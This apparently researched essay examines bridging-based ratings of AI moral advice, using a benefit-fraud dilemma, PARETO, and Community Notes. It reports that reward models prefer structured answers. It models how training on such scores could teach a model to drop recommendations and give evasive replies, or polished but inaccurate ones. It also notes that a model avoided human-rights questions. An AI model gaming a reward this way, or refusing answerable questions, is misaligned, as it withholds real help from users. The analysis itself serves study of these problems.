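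A rater who starts out disagreeing with a text may approve of it because they respect it despite still disagreeing, or because it changed their mind. Changing their mind is good if the text contains a good argument. But in the trolley experiment, advice changed people's judgments about as much when it gave no argument, so approval from raters who were persuaded doesn't necessarily show that the text is good.

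The acceptable statements also stayed closer to the majority's position than to the minority's. Using a numerical measure of the positions expressed in the texts, Tessler and colleagues estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, the same as the minority's average share of the group. The weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms, still below the 0.5 that a rule averaging the two camps would have given.

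Later commentators have mostly questioned how the method would work in public life. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the system may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would give them less influence on the result. The same problem could affect any developer who replaced human raters with predicted ones. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships that are part of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people can't build such relationships through private exchanges with a machine, and that their system doesn't check facts.

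### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues ran dialogues with much higher stakes in 2024. They first held a separate dialogue within each of three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Participants named actions they would not accept from the other side and actions they would not take themselves. The actions one group would not accept were often ones another group had ruled out. For instance, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and the Israeli Jews had ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians.

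About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue. The organisers identified responses that had support across the groups, used a language model to turn them into clear statements, and asked Israeli and Palestinian reviewers to check the wording. The participants voted on the final versions, so the reported support does not depend on a model's predictions. Here are four of the ten published statements, each with the level of agreement in the group that agreed least.

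| Statement | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| End the occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

These figures are impressive for a joint process during a war, and some of the statements make specific demands. But Konya and colleagues describe their work as a case study, not research. The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, there was no comparison group, and the organisers published only a selection of the results.

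The figures also don't establish cross-prior approval. The groups differed in nationality and experience, but nobody recorded whether they disagreed about a ceasefire beforehand. If nearly all of the peacebuilders already wanted one, the 92% agreement shows only that people of different nationalities shared a verdict.

Konya and colleagues also warn that vague or harmless statements tend to attract agreement more easily than concrete ones, so a process that selects only for agreement may produce too little that is usable. In their results, the statement about occupation and settlements had the lowest support of the ten. The demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages was concrete and still ranked first in importance. Combining two demands may have helped, because people with different priorities could each find theirs in the statement.

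### When one person has to act

The question about the friend who claimed benefits while working differs from all of these cases in ways that could change the result. A policy statement can often combine what two sides want, as the one about speed limits did, but the user will either report the friend or not.

People may also want different things from the two kinds of answer. Someone who reads a balanced answer about the death penalty doesn't have to decide anything, and may think that an AI system should not take sides in politics. The user, who has asked what to do, could find the same even-handedness frustrating, particularly if she already knew the arguments. The participants in PARETO were judging answers to a stranger's question and had no decision to make themselves. Only 2% of the favourable comments on balanced answers gave practical next steps as a reason, but this may be weak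 evidence of how much such steps matter to a person who needs advice.

Tessler and colleagues point out that people may also endorse a group statement because it fairly records a disagreement, even if it doesn't match their own view. Everyone in a group could approve of "Some of us would report her and some of us would not," but that statement wouldn't help a user decide whether to report her.

Agreement bias may be weaker or stronger for personal dilemmas than for political issues. Many PARETO participants had probably held their views on abortion or guns for years, whereas a rater might form a verdict about the friend a minute before reading the advice. That could make it easier for raters to approve an answer they disagree with. But raters who have faced a similar choice may take the advice as a judgment on what they did.

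Park and colleagues' 2026 experiment used personal dilemmas but didn't record participants' own verdicts, so it can't fill the gap. A closer test would keep PARETO's design but replace the policy questions with dilemmas like the user's. It would also need answers that put both cases fairly and then recommend one option, as many people would expect a good adviser to do. None of the three types of answer that Stray and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write did this, because the one-sided answers argued like advocates and the balanced ones declined to choose.

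## When does the bias cancel, and when does it survive?

In the opening example, each rater added 60 points to a reply whose verdict matched their own. Averaging the two camps cancelled this bonus because every committed reply matched exactly one camp. A balanced reply matches neither, so to compare it with committed replies we need to know how much of the 60 points is a reward for agreeing and how much is a penalty for disagreeing.

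### Rewards and penalties

The following model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows when the bias cancels and when it survives. Its letters have different meanings from those in earlier calculations. A camp gives approval *q* to an answer that takes no side, so *q* stands for the answer's quality. Approval rises by *g* (the gain) if the answer shares the camp's verdict and falls by *d* (the deduction) if it opposes that verdict. A matching answer therefore gets *g* + *d* more approval than an opposed answer of equal quality.

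A committed answer gets *q* + *g* from its own camp and *q* − *d* from the other, while a balanced answer gets *q* from both. Let *w* be the share of raters in the committed answer's camp.

| Rule | Committed answer | Balanced answer | At equal quality, the committed answer wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval | *q* + *wg* − (1 − *w*)*d* | *q* | *w* is above *d*/(*g* + *d*) |
| Camp mean | *q* + (*g* − *d*)/2 | *q* | *g* is greater than *d* |
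| Product rule | (*q* + *g*)(*q* − *d*) | *q*² | *g* is greater than *qd*/(*q* − *d*) |
| Max-min rule | *q* − *d* | *q* | never |

Under the camp mean, the bias cancels only if *g* = *d*. If people dislike being contradicted more than they like being agreed with, a committed answer loses to an equally good balanced one. The simplified Community Notes intercept is the camp mean minus a constant, so the same condition applies to it.

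The max-min rule can't cancel the bias in this comparison, because *g* doesn't appear in its score. Maximum equal approval also picks the balanced answer here, because the camps' ratings of the committed answer always differ by *g* + *d*.

### The size of the penalty in PARETO

PARETO's average scores for answers on political issues give rough values for the model. In both camps, the reward for agreement (*g*) is about 0.06 and the penalty for disagreement (*d*) is about 0.21, three and a half times as large.

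With these values, balanced answers have a camp mean about 0.075 higher than one-sided answers (0.685 against 0.61). To draw level, a one-sided answer would have to make up more in quality than the entire range among the five models' default answers, whose camp means ran from 0.605 for Grok to 0.67 for Claude. Under the max-min rule, the balanced answers' lead grows to about 0.20.

Under overall approval, a one-sided answer needs a camp share of *d*/(*g* + *d*) = 0.21/0.27, or 78%, to win. With a 70–30 split, like the one over the fraudulent friend, the balanced answer would still lead the majority's answer by about 0.02, and a bridging rule would widen that lead.

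PARETO's balanced answers differed from its one-sided answers in more than whether they took a side. Stray and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the two one-sided arguments first, then write a balanced answer with a shorter version of each. They told it to open the balanced answer by addressing the user's question and to close by relating the trade-offs to that question. They gave no such instructions for the one-sided answers, which presented contested arguments as facts. Raters may have disliked that style even when they agreed with the conclusion.

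If such differences made the balanced answers better by *k* in both camps, the estimate of *g* would be too low by *k* and the estimate of *d* too high by *k*. Their sum would still be 0.27, so PARETO is better evidence about the total effect of taking a side than about how that effect divides into reward and penalty. If *k* were 0.075, *g* and *d* would both be 0.135 and the camp mean would not be biased against commitment, but the max-min rule would still subtract 0.135 from every committed answer.

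Participants' comments don't show how large *k* is. People who liked an answer praised its respectful, neutral tone in 88% of comments on balanced answers and 78% of comments on one-sided ones. But they praised its clarity and conciseness in 72% of comments on balanced answers and 87% of comments on one-sided ones.

### When one camp is less tolerant

PARETO's averages are almost the same for both camps, but the camps may react differently to a given dilemma. Some people who oppose reporting the friend might see it as a betrayal, while those who favour reporting might see silence as an understandable weakness. Suppose that *g* is 0.06 in both camps, but *d* is 0.30 in the "don't report" camp and only 0.10 in the "report" camp. Three replies of equal quality then score as follows.

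| Reply | "Report" camp | "Don't report" camp | Camp mean | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Report" | *q* + 0.06 | *q* − 0.30 | *q* − 0.12 | *q* − 0.30 |
| "Don't report" | *q* − 0.10 | *q* + 0.06 | *q* − 0.02 | *q* − 0.10 |
| Balanced | *q* | *q* | *q* | *q* |

The less tolerant camp's verdict scores 0.10 higher under the camp mean and 0.20 higher under the max-min rule, although the replies are equally good. Neither rule weights camps by size, so a harsh minority has this advantage even with 30 of the 100 raters. In this case, overall approval puts the two committed replies almost level, because the majority's larger size offsets the minority's harsher ratings.

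In general, the camp mean favours one verdict over the other by half the difference between the two camps' values of *g* + *d*, so an unusually large reward for agreement has the same effect as an unusually large penalty. Abortion may be an example. If opponents of legal abortion had rated matching answers 0.75, their 26% drop in approval for balanced answers would make their *g* about 0.20. If *g* were 0.06 in the other camp and *d* were the same in both, an answer against legal abortion would score about 0.07 higher than an equally good answer in favour.

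Raters who understand the rule could exploit this. If everyone in a camp marks opposed replies down by an extra 0.10, those replies lose 0.05 under the camp mean, but the full 0.10 under the max-min rule if that camp already rates them lower than the other camp does.

A different problem arises when one camp gives lower scores to everything, which could happen if people who distrust AI are more common on one side. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI systems outscored humans on empathy mainly among participants who had initially preferred to talk to an AI. The researchers had a language model code how empathetic the AI's messages were, and the results suggested that these participants had experienced the messages differently, not that they had received better ones.

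A uniform shift like this doesn't change the order of replies under the camp mean, but it can change the order under the max-min rule. If *g* and *d* have PARETO's values in both camps, but the "report" camp scores every reply 0.10 lower, the "report" reply's lowest score is *q* − 0.21, from its opponents, while the "don't report" reply's is *q* − 0.31. Distrust of AI has given the "report" verdict a 0.10 advantage. A developer could prevent this by first subtracting each camp's average score, as long as both camps rate the same replies and those replies represent the two verdicts equally.

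Correcting for unequal intolerance is harder, because a larger gap in one camp may instead mean that the replies it opposes are worse. People in the harsher camp could also argue that their reaction is appropriate. If reporting a friend is a serious betrayal, a good judge should strongly disapprove of advice to do it, and the correction would discard that judgment.

### Biases that both camps share

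The problems so far arise because the camps react differently. But if both camps raise an answer's score by the same amount for a bad reason, the camp mean and the lowest camp score both rise by that amount. The difference between the camps' scores stays the same, so comparing them can't reveal the error.

In the opening example, the well-argued "report" reply had 90% approval in one camp and 30% in the other, and the badly argued one had 70% and 10%. If a developer made the badly argued reply warmer and tidier, and this added 25 points in each camp, that reply would have 95% and 35% and would beat the better argument under every rule in the table above. The added approval from opponents would be real cross-prior approval, but it would come from the reply's presentation.

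#### Length and formatting

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of presentation, since an answer with a list may also contain more useful information.

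The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each and three human judgments per pair. On average, people slightly disliked these features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices). Raters may notice padding or flattery when little else distinguishes two answers, though the exaggeration could also have made these features easier to spot.

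Reward models behaved differently on the same pairs. Their choices correlated with the features at +0.36, and they scored the more structured answer higher 89.5% of the time. A developer who replaces raters with models that predict each camp's approval might therefore introduce a shared bias that the raters barely had. Adding training examples in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one lowered the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

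Other evidence also suggests that these biases are modest in people. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on people's choices, with a consistent but small preference for longer answers and a slight one for positive, supportive answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares AI models, also warns that an answer's opening may sway people too much and that a fast answer may seem more reliable. It adds that many such effects come from ordinary human judgment rather than careless rating, so they are hard to prevent while collecting votes.

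Holding presentation constant is easier. Before showing answers to participants, Stray and colleagues limited them to roughly the same length and removed bold text, italics and large headings. A developer testing moral advice could do the same.

#### Warmth and polish

Warmth is harder to standardise, because kindness can be part of good advice to someone in distress. According to the literature review in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), perceived warmth strongly predicts trust in AI and can make uncertain people more willing to accept an AI's answer. A warm reply could therefore gain approval from both camps even if its argument is no better.

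This would matter more if warmth made models less accurate, as the title of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) suggests. But *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth is to blame. It compares versions of three models trained on warm conversations with versions trained on conversations with no added tone, using school-level maths problems. The warm version of Llama scored 0.41 and the no-tone version 0.25. For DeepSeek-R1 the scores were 0.59 and 0.55, both far below the original model's 0.82, so much of the loss seems to come from the additional training itself. Qwen3 did slightly worse with warmth, at 0.80 against 0.84. Maths scores are weak evidence about the quality of moral advice, but these suggest that a warm tone need not make a model less accurate.

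People may also prefer the way AI systems write. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated relationship advice by AI systems above advice by people for overall quality and for two of three kinds of empathy, even when the researchers had labelled the AI's advice as human. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the same false label raised the reply's quality rating. Both results could hold if the text and the label both affect ratings and the label's effect depends on the setting. The preference for AI writing could reflect better advice, smoother prose or both.

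#### Confident tone

An adviser's confidence also seems to influence people, though not always in the same direction. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from an AI system that had either high or low certainty. High certainty raised participants' confidence in their own decisions by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, while correct advice raised it by only about 0.14. These figures measure confidence in a decision rather than approval of the advice.

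The title result of *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) suggests that confidence has the opposite effect for accusations. Telling the user to report her friend amounts to accusing the friend of fraud, so confident wording might lower that reply's ratings and raise those of the opposite reply. If so, confidence would not favour both verdicts equally, and a developer would need to test its effect separately for each recommendation.

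#### What people like and what helps them

Researchers can rarely check whether well-liked advice is also good, but they can when the advice concerns factual claims. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. After a first guess, participants could ask for advice in one of eight styles and then change their answer. They most liked a style that offered plausible but tangential context, but their accuracy improved most with step-by-step explanations and with direct statements of the key evidence.

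The study was exploratory. It used only five claims for each style, and the researchers wrote most of the advice by hand, so some of the difference may come from the claims rather than the styles. Still, if people can prefer a less useful style when every claim has a correct answer, there is no reason to assume they won't do the same with moral advice, where nobody can tell them afterwards that they were wrong.

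Asking raters more questions may not help much. PARETO's seven statements covered fairness and trust as well as approval, but responses to them rose and fell together, and Stray and colleagues concluded that the statements measured a single underlying attitude. A rater who likes the tone of an answer may rate it higher on everything.

#### Moral assumptions

Shared moral biases are the hardest to detect. Both camps might assume that the friend is the only wrongdoer, even though the employer who pays her in cash may also be breaking the law. A reply that raised this could annoy the "report" camp by seeming to excuse her and the "don't report" camp by making the matter more serious. Both camps would then rate the reply badly, and a bridging rule would count their agreement as evidence against it.

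PARETO's comments contain a possible example of an error that both camps share. Among people who strongly disliked an answer, 6% to 7% objected that it applied cost-benefit reasoning to a moral question, whether the answer was default, one-sided or balanced. The published figures don't divide these comments by camp. But if both camps have this objection, answers that weigh costs and benefits will lose approval on both sides, whether or not such reasoning is appropriate. A philosopher who thinks that consequences determine what is right would call the objection a mistake, while others would call it wise, and we can't tell from the ratings who is correct.

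All of PARETO's participants lived in the US. A developer could look for shared assumptions by recruiting raters from other countries or religious traditions, but this would reveal only assumptions that the new raters don't share.

### What opponents' agreement is evidence of

Cross-prior approval is appealing because an opponent's approval is hard to win. In the opening example, suppose a "report" reply is equally likely to be well or badly argued. Someone in the "report" camp would approve it 90% of the time if it were well argued and 70% if it were not, so their approval raises the chance that it is well argued from 50% to only 56%. An opponent would approve it 30% of the time if it were well argued and 10% if it were not, so an opponent's approval raises the chance to 75%.

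Disapproval, unlike approval, is more informative when it comes from a supporter of reporting. A supporter's disapproval lowers the chance that the reply is well argued to 25%, while an opponent's lowers it only to 44%. In this example, the most informative ratings go against the rater's own verdict. The camp mean uses ratings from both camps, but the max-min rule usually ignores those from the camp that a committed reply sides with.

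Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, gave the classic argument for adding up many such ratings to become nearly certain. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry on his result and its successors, explains that he assumed each voter is more likely than not to be right and that voters are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

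The theorem would give the majority's verdict enormous weight in the case of the fraudulent friend. Suppose both verdicts are equally likely to be correct at first, and each of the 100 raters has an independent 55% chance of choosing the correct one. After a 70–30 vote for reporting, the odds that the user should report would be (0.55/0.45)⁴⁰, or about 3,000 to 1. Few people would accept that such a small individual advantage can settle a moral dispute.

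The weak point in Condorcet's calculation is its assumption that raters err independently. Raters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes if they have the same evidence, concepts or surroundings. *Jury Theorems* calls these influences common causes. They usually make people's errors coincide, so an additional rater adds less new information than the calculation assumes.

Raters of AI advice all read the same text, so their judgments have a common cause. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that such jurors respond to the shared evidence rather than directly to the defendant's guilt or innocence. If the reply about the friend invents a convincing but false penalty for benefit fraud, both camps may believe it. Recruiting another thousand raters would measure more precisely how the reply affects people, but it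 would not show that the penalty is false.

Requiring approval from opposed camps removes one important common cause, the wish to see a particular verdict confirmed, but leaves the others in place. Suppose half of all replies are well argued, and a quarter of the rest have a flaw that neither camp can notice. Both camps would rate those flawed replies exactly like well-argued ones. Even with unlimited ratings, a reply that looked good to both camps would have only an 80% chance of being well argued (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125)).

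Stray and colleagues are more optimistic about opponents as critics. They expect people to reject weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other, which would push AI systems towards accurate answers. They point to research in which political motives helped crowdsourced fact-checking, but leave the effect on AI systems' accuracy as a question for future work. Their expectation seems plausible for flaws that hurt one side, since that side has a reason to look for them. Neither side has a particular reason to look for flaws that hurt both sides equally or hurt neither.

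*Jury Theorems* describes a tension between assuming that raters are usually right and assuming that their errors are independent. People may be right about most dilemmas but wrong about a kind in which appearances mislead nearly everyone. Their errors are independent only if we consider cases with the same misleading features separately, and in those cases the typical rater may do worse than a coin toss. The theorems also require a correct answer, so they apply more easily to whether a reply describes the law accurately than to whether the user should report her friend.

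The way raters are rewarded can weaken their independence further. In September 2022, Community Notes began to base contributors' right to write notes on how well their ratings matched the final labels. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, reconstructed raters' viewpoints before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, ratings became less correlated with how well the rater's viewpoint fitted the note's (0.79 before the change, 0.53 after).

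Alimohammadi and colleagues think the link between viewpoint and ratings weakened because minority raters were moving towards the result they expected, though people may instead have been judging notes more fairly. The timing makes the first explanation hard to establish, because Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022 and much else about the platform changed. In support of this explanation, they found that existing contributors' viewpoints shifted more than those of people who joined after the change.

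If Alimohammadi and colleagues are right, some apparent agreement between opponents reflects raters' guesses about which notes will pass. They propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent once the model has accounted for the note and the rater's viewpoint, even if those raters often disagree with the consensus. A developer who pays people to rate moral advice can take the simpler step of making sure that neither their pay nor their future work depends on agreeing with other raters.

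## Do these rules favour evasive moral advice?

A writer can win over opponents by making a better case or by leaving out whatever they would object to. Critics of bridging fear that it rewards leaving things out and so produces bland text. But at least four different replies to the user with the fraudulent friend might strike people as bland, and only two of them are evasive.

### Four kinds of bland reply

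| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't advise you on whether to report someone." |
| Vague reply | "Be honest, be kind and stay true to your values." |
| Balanced reply | "Reporting her would protect money that other people need, but she might lose her home. Find out whether she could live on her wages." |
| Shared recommendation | "Tell her this week that you know. Urge her to stop claiming and to contact the benefit office before it contacts her." |

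The refusal and the vague reply are evasive, but the shared recommendation is a definite answer that the two camps can accept for different reasons. The "report" camp may like it because the fraud would stop, and the "don't report" camp because the user would not be going behind her friend's back. Following it would mean having a very awkward conversation, though it may look bland because few people object to it.

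Bridging rules could favour the shared recommendation too. If 70% of each camp approved of it, it would beat all four replies in the earlier comparison under the camp mean, max-min and product rules, though not under overall approval. A rule can therefore favour uncontroversial replies without favouring evasive ones. However, nobody appears to have asked opposed camps to rate all four kinds of reply to the same dilemma.

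In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) compare similar options for political questions. They argue that no answer can be fully neutral, so developers have to choose among approximations. Four of their techniques apply to a single answer. Refusal means declining to respond, and avoidance means giving a related response that doesn't answer the question. Reasonable pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views. Output transparency means letting an answer take a side but labelling its bias. The table gives the researchers' judgments of these techniques, which they did not test on users.

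| Technique | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair to all views | Respects the user's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Refusal, avoidance and pluralism all count as fair, so a developer who measured only fairness would have no reason to prefer a balanced answer to a refusal. The two differ in usefulness and in how much control they give the user. Raters deciding whether they approve of a reply presumably weigh fairness, usefulness and control, but nobody knows how much weight each gets.

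Avoidance can also involve specific facts. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone who asks how much of a budget should go to schools and is told only that schools serve pupils aged 5 to 18. An equivalent reply to the user would be "Unemployment benefit is for people without paid work, and the benefit office has a phone line for reports." Both camps could accept every word, but it wouldn't tell her whether to call. Fisher and colleagues warn that plain facts can suggest an opinion, since stating the current budget share may look like endorsing it. Mentioning the phone line could likewise look like a nudge to report.

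They also argue that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. For the user, it favours leaving things as they are. If the AI declines to advise her and she does nothing, her friend keeps the money and the "don't report" camp gets the outcome it wanted. So a reply can be equally unpopular with both camps and still help one of them.

AI systems were already giving balanced answers without any bridging rule. In Fisher and colleagues' tests of older models, GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same for 68.8% of questions about universal human rights and avoided another 16.7%, although the researchers thought these questions called for a direct answer. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched human judgments only 75% of the time in a small check.

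### Divisive subjects do worse

The evidence that bridging holds back contested subjects is better than the evidence that it makes individual texts evasive. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied how bridging would rank 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging could raise the quality of the top-ranked websites but also push down links about controversial topics. The researchers suggest that platforms may need to take topics into account if they want each topic to keep its share of attention.

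The problem comes from ranking different topics together. A careful article about abortion is ranked against a bread recipe, which nobody opposes. A developer who only compares replies to the same dilemma avoids this. But the problem returns if the developer pools replies to many dilemmas and trains only on those above a fixed score. Replies about returning a lost wallet would reach that score more often than replies about reporting a friend, so the model would have the fewest training examples on the questions that divide people most.

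Community Notes uses a fixed threshold, and most notes fail to reach it. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one, but also that 12.5% did. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be slightly off or cover a different set of posts. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the proportion of notes with the helpful label had been broadly declining since May 2024.

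Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, give more recent figures in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Among human-written notes that had received at least ten ratings or already had a definite label, 10.4% were labelled helpful and 9.0% unhelpful in June 2026, leaving about four in five undecided.

Some notes fail because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of all undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for success. But too few ratings can't explain the four in five above, since those notes all had at least ten. Their raters may have split by viewpoint, or both sides may have found the notes mediocre or unnecessary.

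Differences between subjects help separate these explanations. The table uses figures from *Two Fault Lines*. Its third column gives the average distance of the notes' factors from zero, which is larger when the notes appeal mainly to one side.

| Subject | Notes | Average distance from zero | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 0.267 | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,183 | 0.253 | 22.2% |
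| AI and technology | 42,665 | 0.284 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 0.307 | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11,640 | 0.431 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 0.438 | 9.0% |

Notes about COVID and vaccines reached the public only a third as often as notes about scams, which people on both sides can recognise. Divisiveness along this one dimension doesn't fully explain such differences, because notes about Ukraine reached the public little more than half as often as notes about AI, despite being only slightly further from zero on it.

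People may write worse notes about COVID than about scams, but *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that even accurate notes are less likely to succeed as the subject becomes more polarising. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) makes the similar criticism that the need for consensus can suppress fact-checks on politically sensitive claims.

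Notes on divisive subjects are also less likely to stay displayed. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30.2% of the displayed notes in its data later disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear, while those on posts about the economy or science were less likely.

Citing better sources may not solve the problem. *Request a Note* reports that ratings were more polarised for notes citing high-quality websites and less polarised for notes citing politically unbiased ones. This is only a correlation, and writers may look for their best sources when they expect disagreement.

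The friend's case involves fraud, the subject on which Community Notes does best, but whether she is cheating isn't what divides the two camps.

An AI adviser can't stay silent as X can, so if it avoids contested points, it has to do so within its reply. A model might learn to mention the penalty and the rent, which both camps accept as relevant, but not that the friend is taking money from people poorer than she is or that reporting her would be a betrayal, even though these could be the most important considerations.

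### Does agreement make wording less specific?

Konya and colleagues warned that vague statements attract agreement more easily than concrete ones, but they did not measure this effect. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues measured how concrete a group's shared language became. In their game, people and AI agents in random pairs described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. After each round, each partner saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were, so the group gradually settled on common wording.

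Groups with 12.5% agents and groups with 75% agents reached similarly strong agreement, but on different kinds of description. In the groups with more agents, descriptions were less concrete on average (2.72 against 2.99) and contained slightly fewer ideas for their length (5.32 against 5.42). The proportion comparing the shape to an animal or object fell from 80% to 5%. Mostly human groups used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while mostly agent groups used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

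Agreement alone can't have caused the difference, because the mostly human groups agreed just as strongly and kept the rabbit description. The agents used similar wording from the start and changed it less than people did, so large numbers of agents pulled everyone towards their descriptions. This suggests a risk for a developer who uses models both to draft the advice and to predict its ratings. But it is weak evidence about moral advice, because "triangle" is no vaguer than "rabbit" and nobody in the game had a prior verdict to defend.

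De and colleagues' experiment is closer to the question, because they merged existing texts to please raters with opposing views. For each post, they used GPT-4o-mini to write 100 candidate notes from the notes people had proposed. A second model predicted how a random sample of Community Notes contributors would rate each candidate, and the Community Notes formula turned these predictions into a score. The highest-scoring candidate that passed further checks became the "Supernote".

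The researchers then showed 42 people, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, a Supernote alongside the best existing note. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. They also rated it higher for context and for addressing all the key claims in the post, so they didn't think it had lost content. But they saw only one of the original notes, so they couldn't tell what the merged version had dropped from the others. The researchers didn't count the facts that survived the merging.

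In one of their examples, some content did get lost. A post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if voters re-elected him. One proposed note said he lacked the authority, another said he was "not going to do it", and a third described a plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. The Supernote combined the legal point with the credit-report plan and left out the prediction.

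That is an improvement in a fact-check, and it was deliberate, because the system rejected any candidate that contained opinion or speculation. But "You should report her" is an opinion, so a developer who copied the method for moral advice without changing this check would reject every recommendation, even if raters liked it.

### Training on the score

A small penalty on commitment matters more when a developer trains a model on the score than when the developer uses it to choose between finished replies. In PARETO, one-sided answers average about 0.075 below balanced ones under the camp mean. Suppose that differences in quality also typically move a reply's score up or down by 0.10. A committed reply would then still outscore a balanced one about 30% of the time, because some committed replies would be good enough to overcome the penalty.

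A model in training doesn't have to rely on such luck. It can keep everything else that raters like and remove the recommendation. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, with a setting called β. A smaller β allows more change. If committed and balanced replies are otherwise equally good, and training works perfectly, the standard formula is:

odds of committing after training = odds before training × e^(−gap/β)

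The gap is the balanced reply's lead in score. Using PARETO's gaps of 0.075 for the camp mean and 0.20 for the max-min rule, the table shows how often a model that committed half the time before training would commit afterwards.

| β | Commits after training on the camp mean | Commits after training on the max-min rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 2% | Less than 0.01% |

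The same formula would also amplify a preference for committed replies. If people asking for personal advice liked recommendations enough for committed replies to score 0.075 higher than evasive ones, the model would commit 82% of the time at a β of 0.05. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how raters respond to moral advice, and PARETO tested only political questions.

In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) objected to Ovadya's proposal on similar grounds. He feared that optimising too hard for bridging would soften public debate and silence some views, and asked whether campaigners should tone down alarming news about the climate. His article is an opinion piece without data. The calculation above shows one way the softening could happen, even if nobody intends it.

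People connected with Community Notes have raised this problem. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while people continued to rate them, and training the AI writers on those ratings. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would respond to a draft, and the note intercept expected from those responses would be the reward.

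Li and colleagues warned that a simple version of this training would lead to a "safe, bland optimum". AI-written notes might converge on a single "optimally inoffensive" style and crowd out more expressive human writers. They suggested also rewarding notes that are new in style or explore a different angle. That might make the texts more varied, but it would do little to reduce evasion, because a model could vary its style and angle and still avoid making a recommendation.

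They also worried that a model could learn to write polished notes that raise the score without being accurate. De and colleagues tested only Supernotes with a predicted score above 0.40, the threshold for publication, but the scores from participants' actual ratings averaged 0.32. This gap is a mild reason for caution about relying on predicted scores. Choosing the highest of many predictions tends to favour overestimates, although these paid participants may also have been stricter than the contributors whose ratings the model had learned to predict.

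X now runs a system much like the one Li and colleagues proposed. Miller and colleagues describe the Community Writer, which uses a version of the Grok model trained on notes that people had found helpful. Each of its writing models drafts up to three notes, and a classifier picks the best from each model, favouring notes that address the post's claims without giving an opinion. Other models filter out drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. The system can also delete a published note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those labelled helpful.

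The system also filters out posts on which its notes seem unlikely to succeed. X offers AI writers several lists of posts to work on. The largest included 73.4% of the posts on which a person had written a successful note, and the Community Writer's filter reduced this share to 55.8%. The filter therefore removed about a quarter of the listed posts where agreement was demonstrably possible, although Miller and colleagues don't report whether the removed posts were more divisive.

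X's limits on AI writers add to the pressure. They depend on a writer's hit rate, the percentage of its notes rated helpful minus the percentage rated unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. This saves volunteers from rating many poor notes, but it also means that a risky note can lower the writer's limit if it is rated unhelpful.

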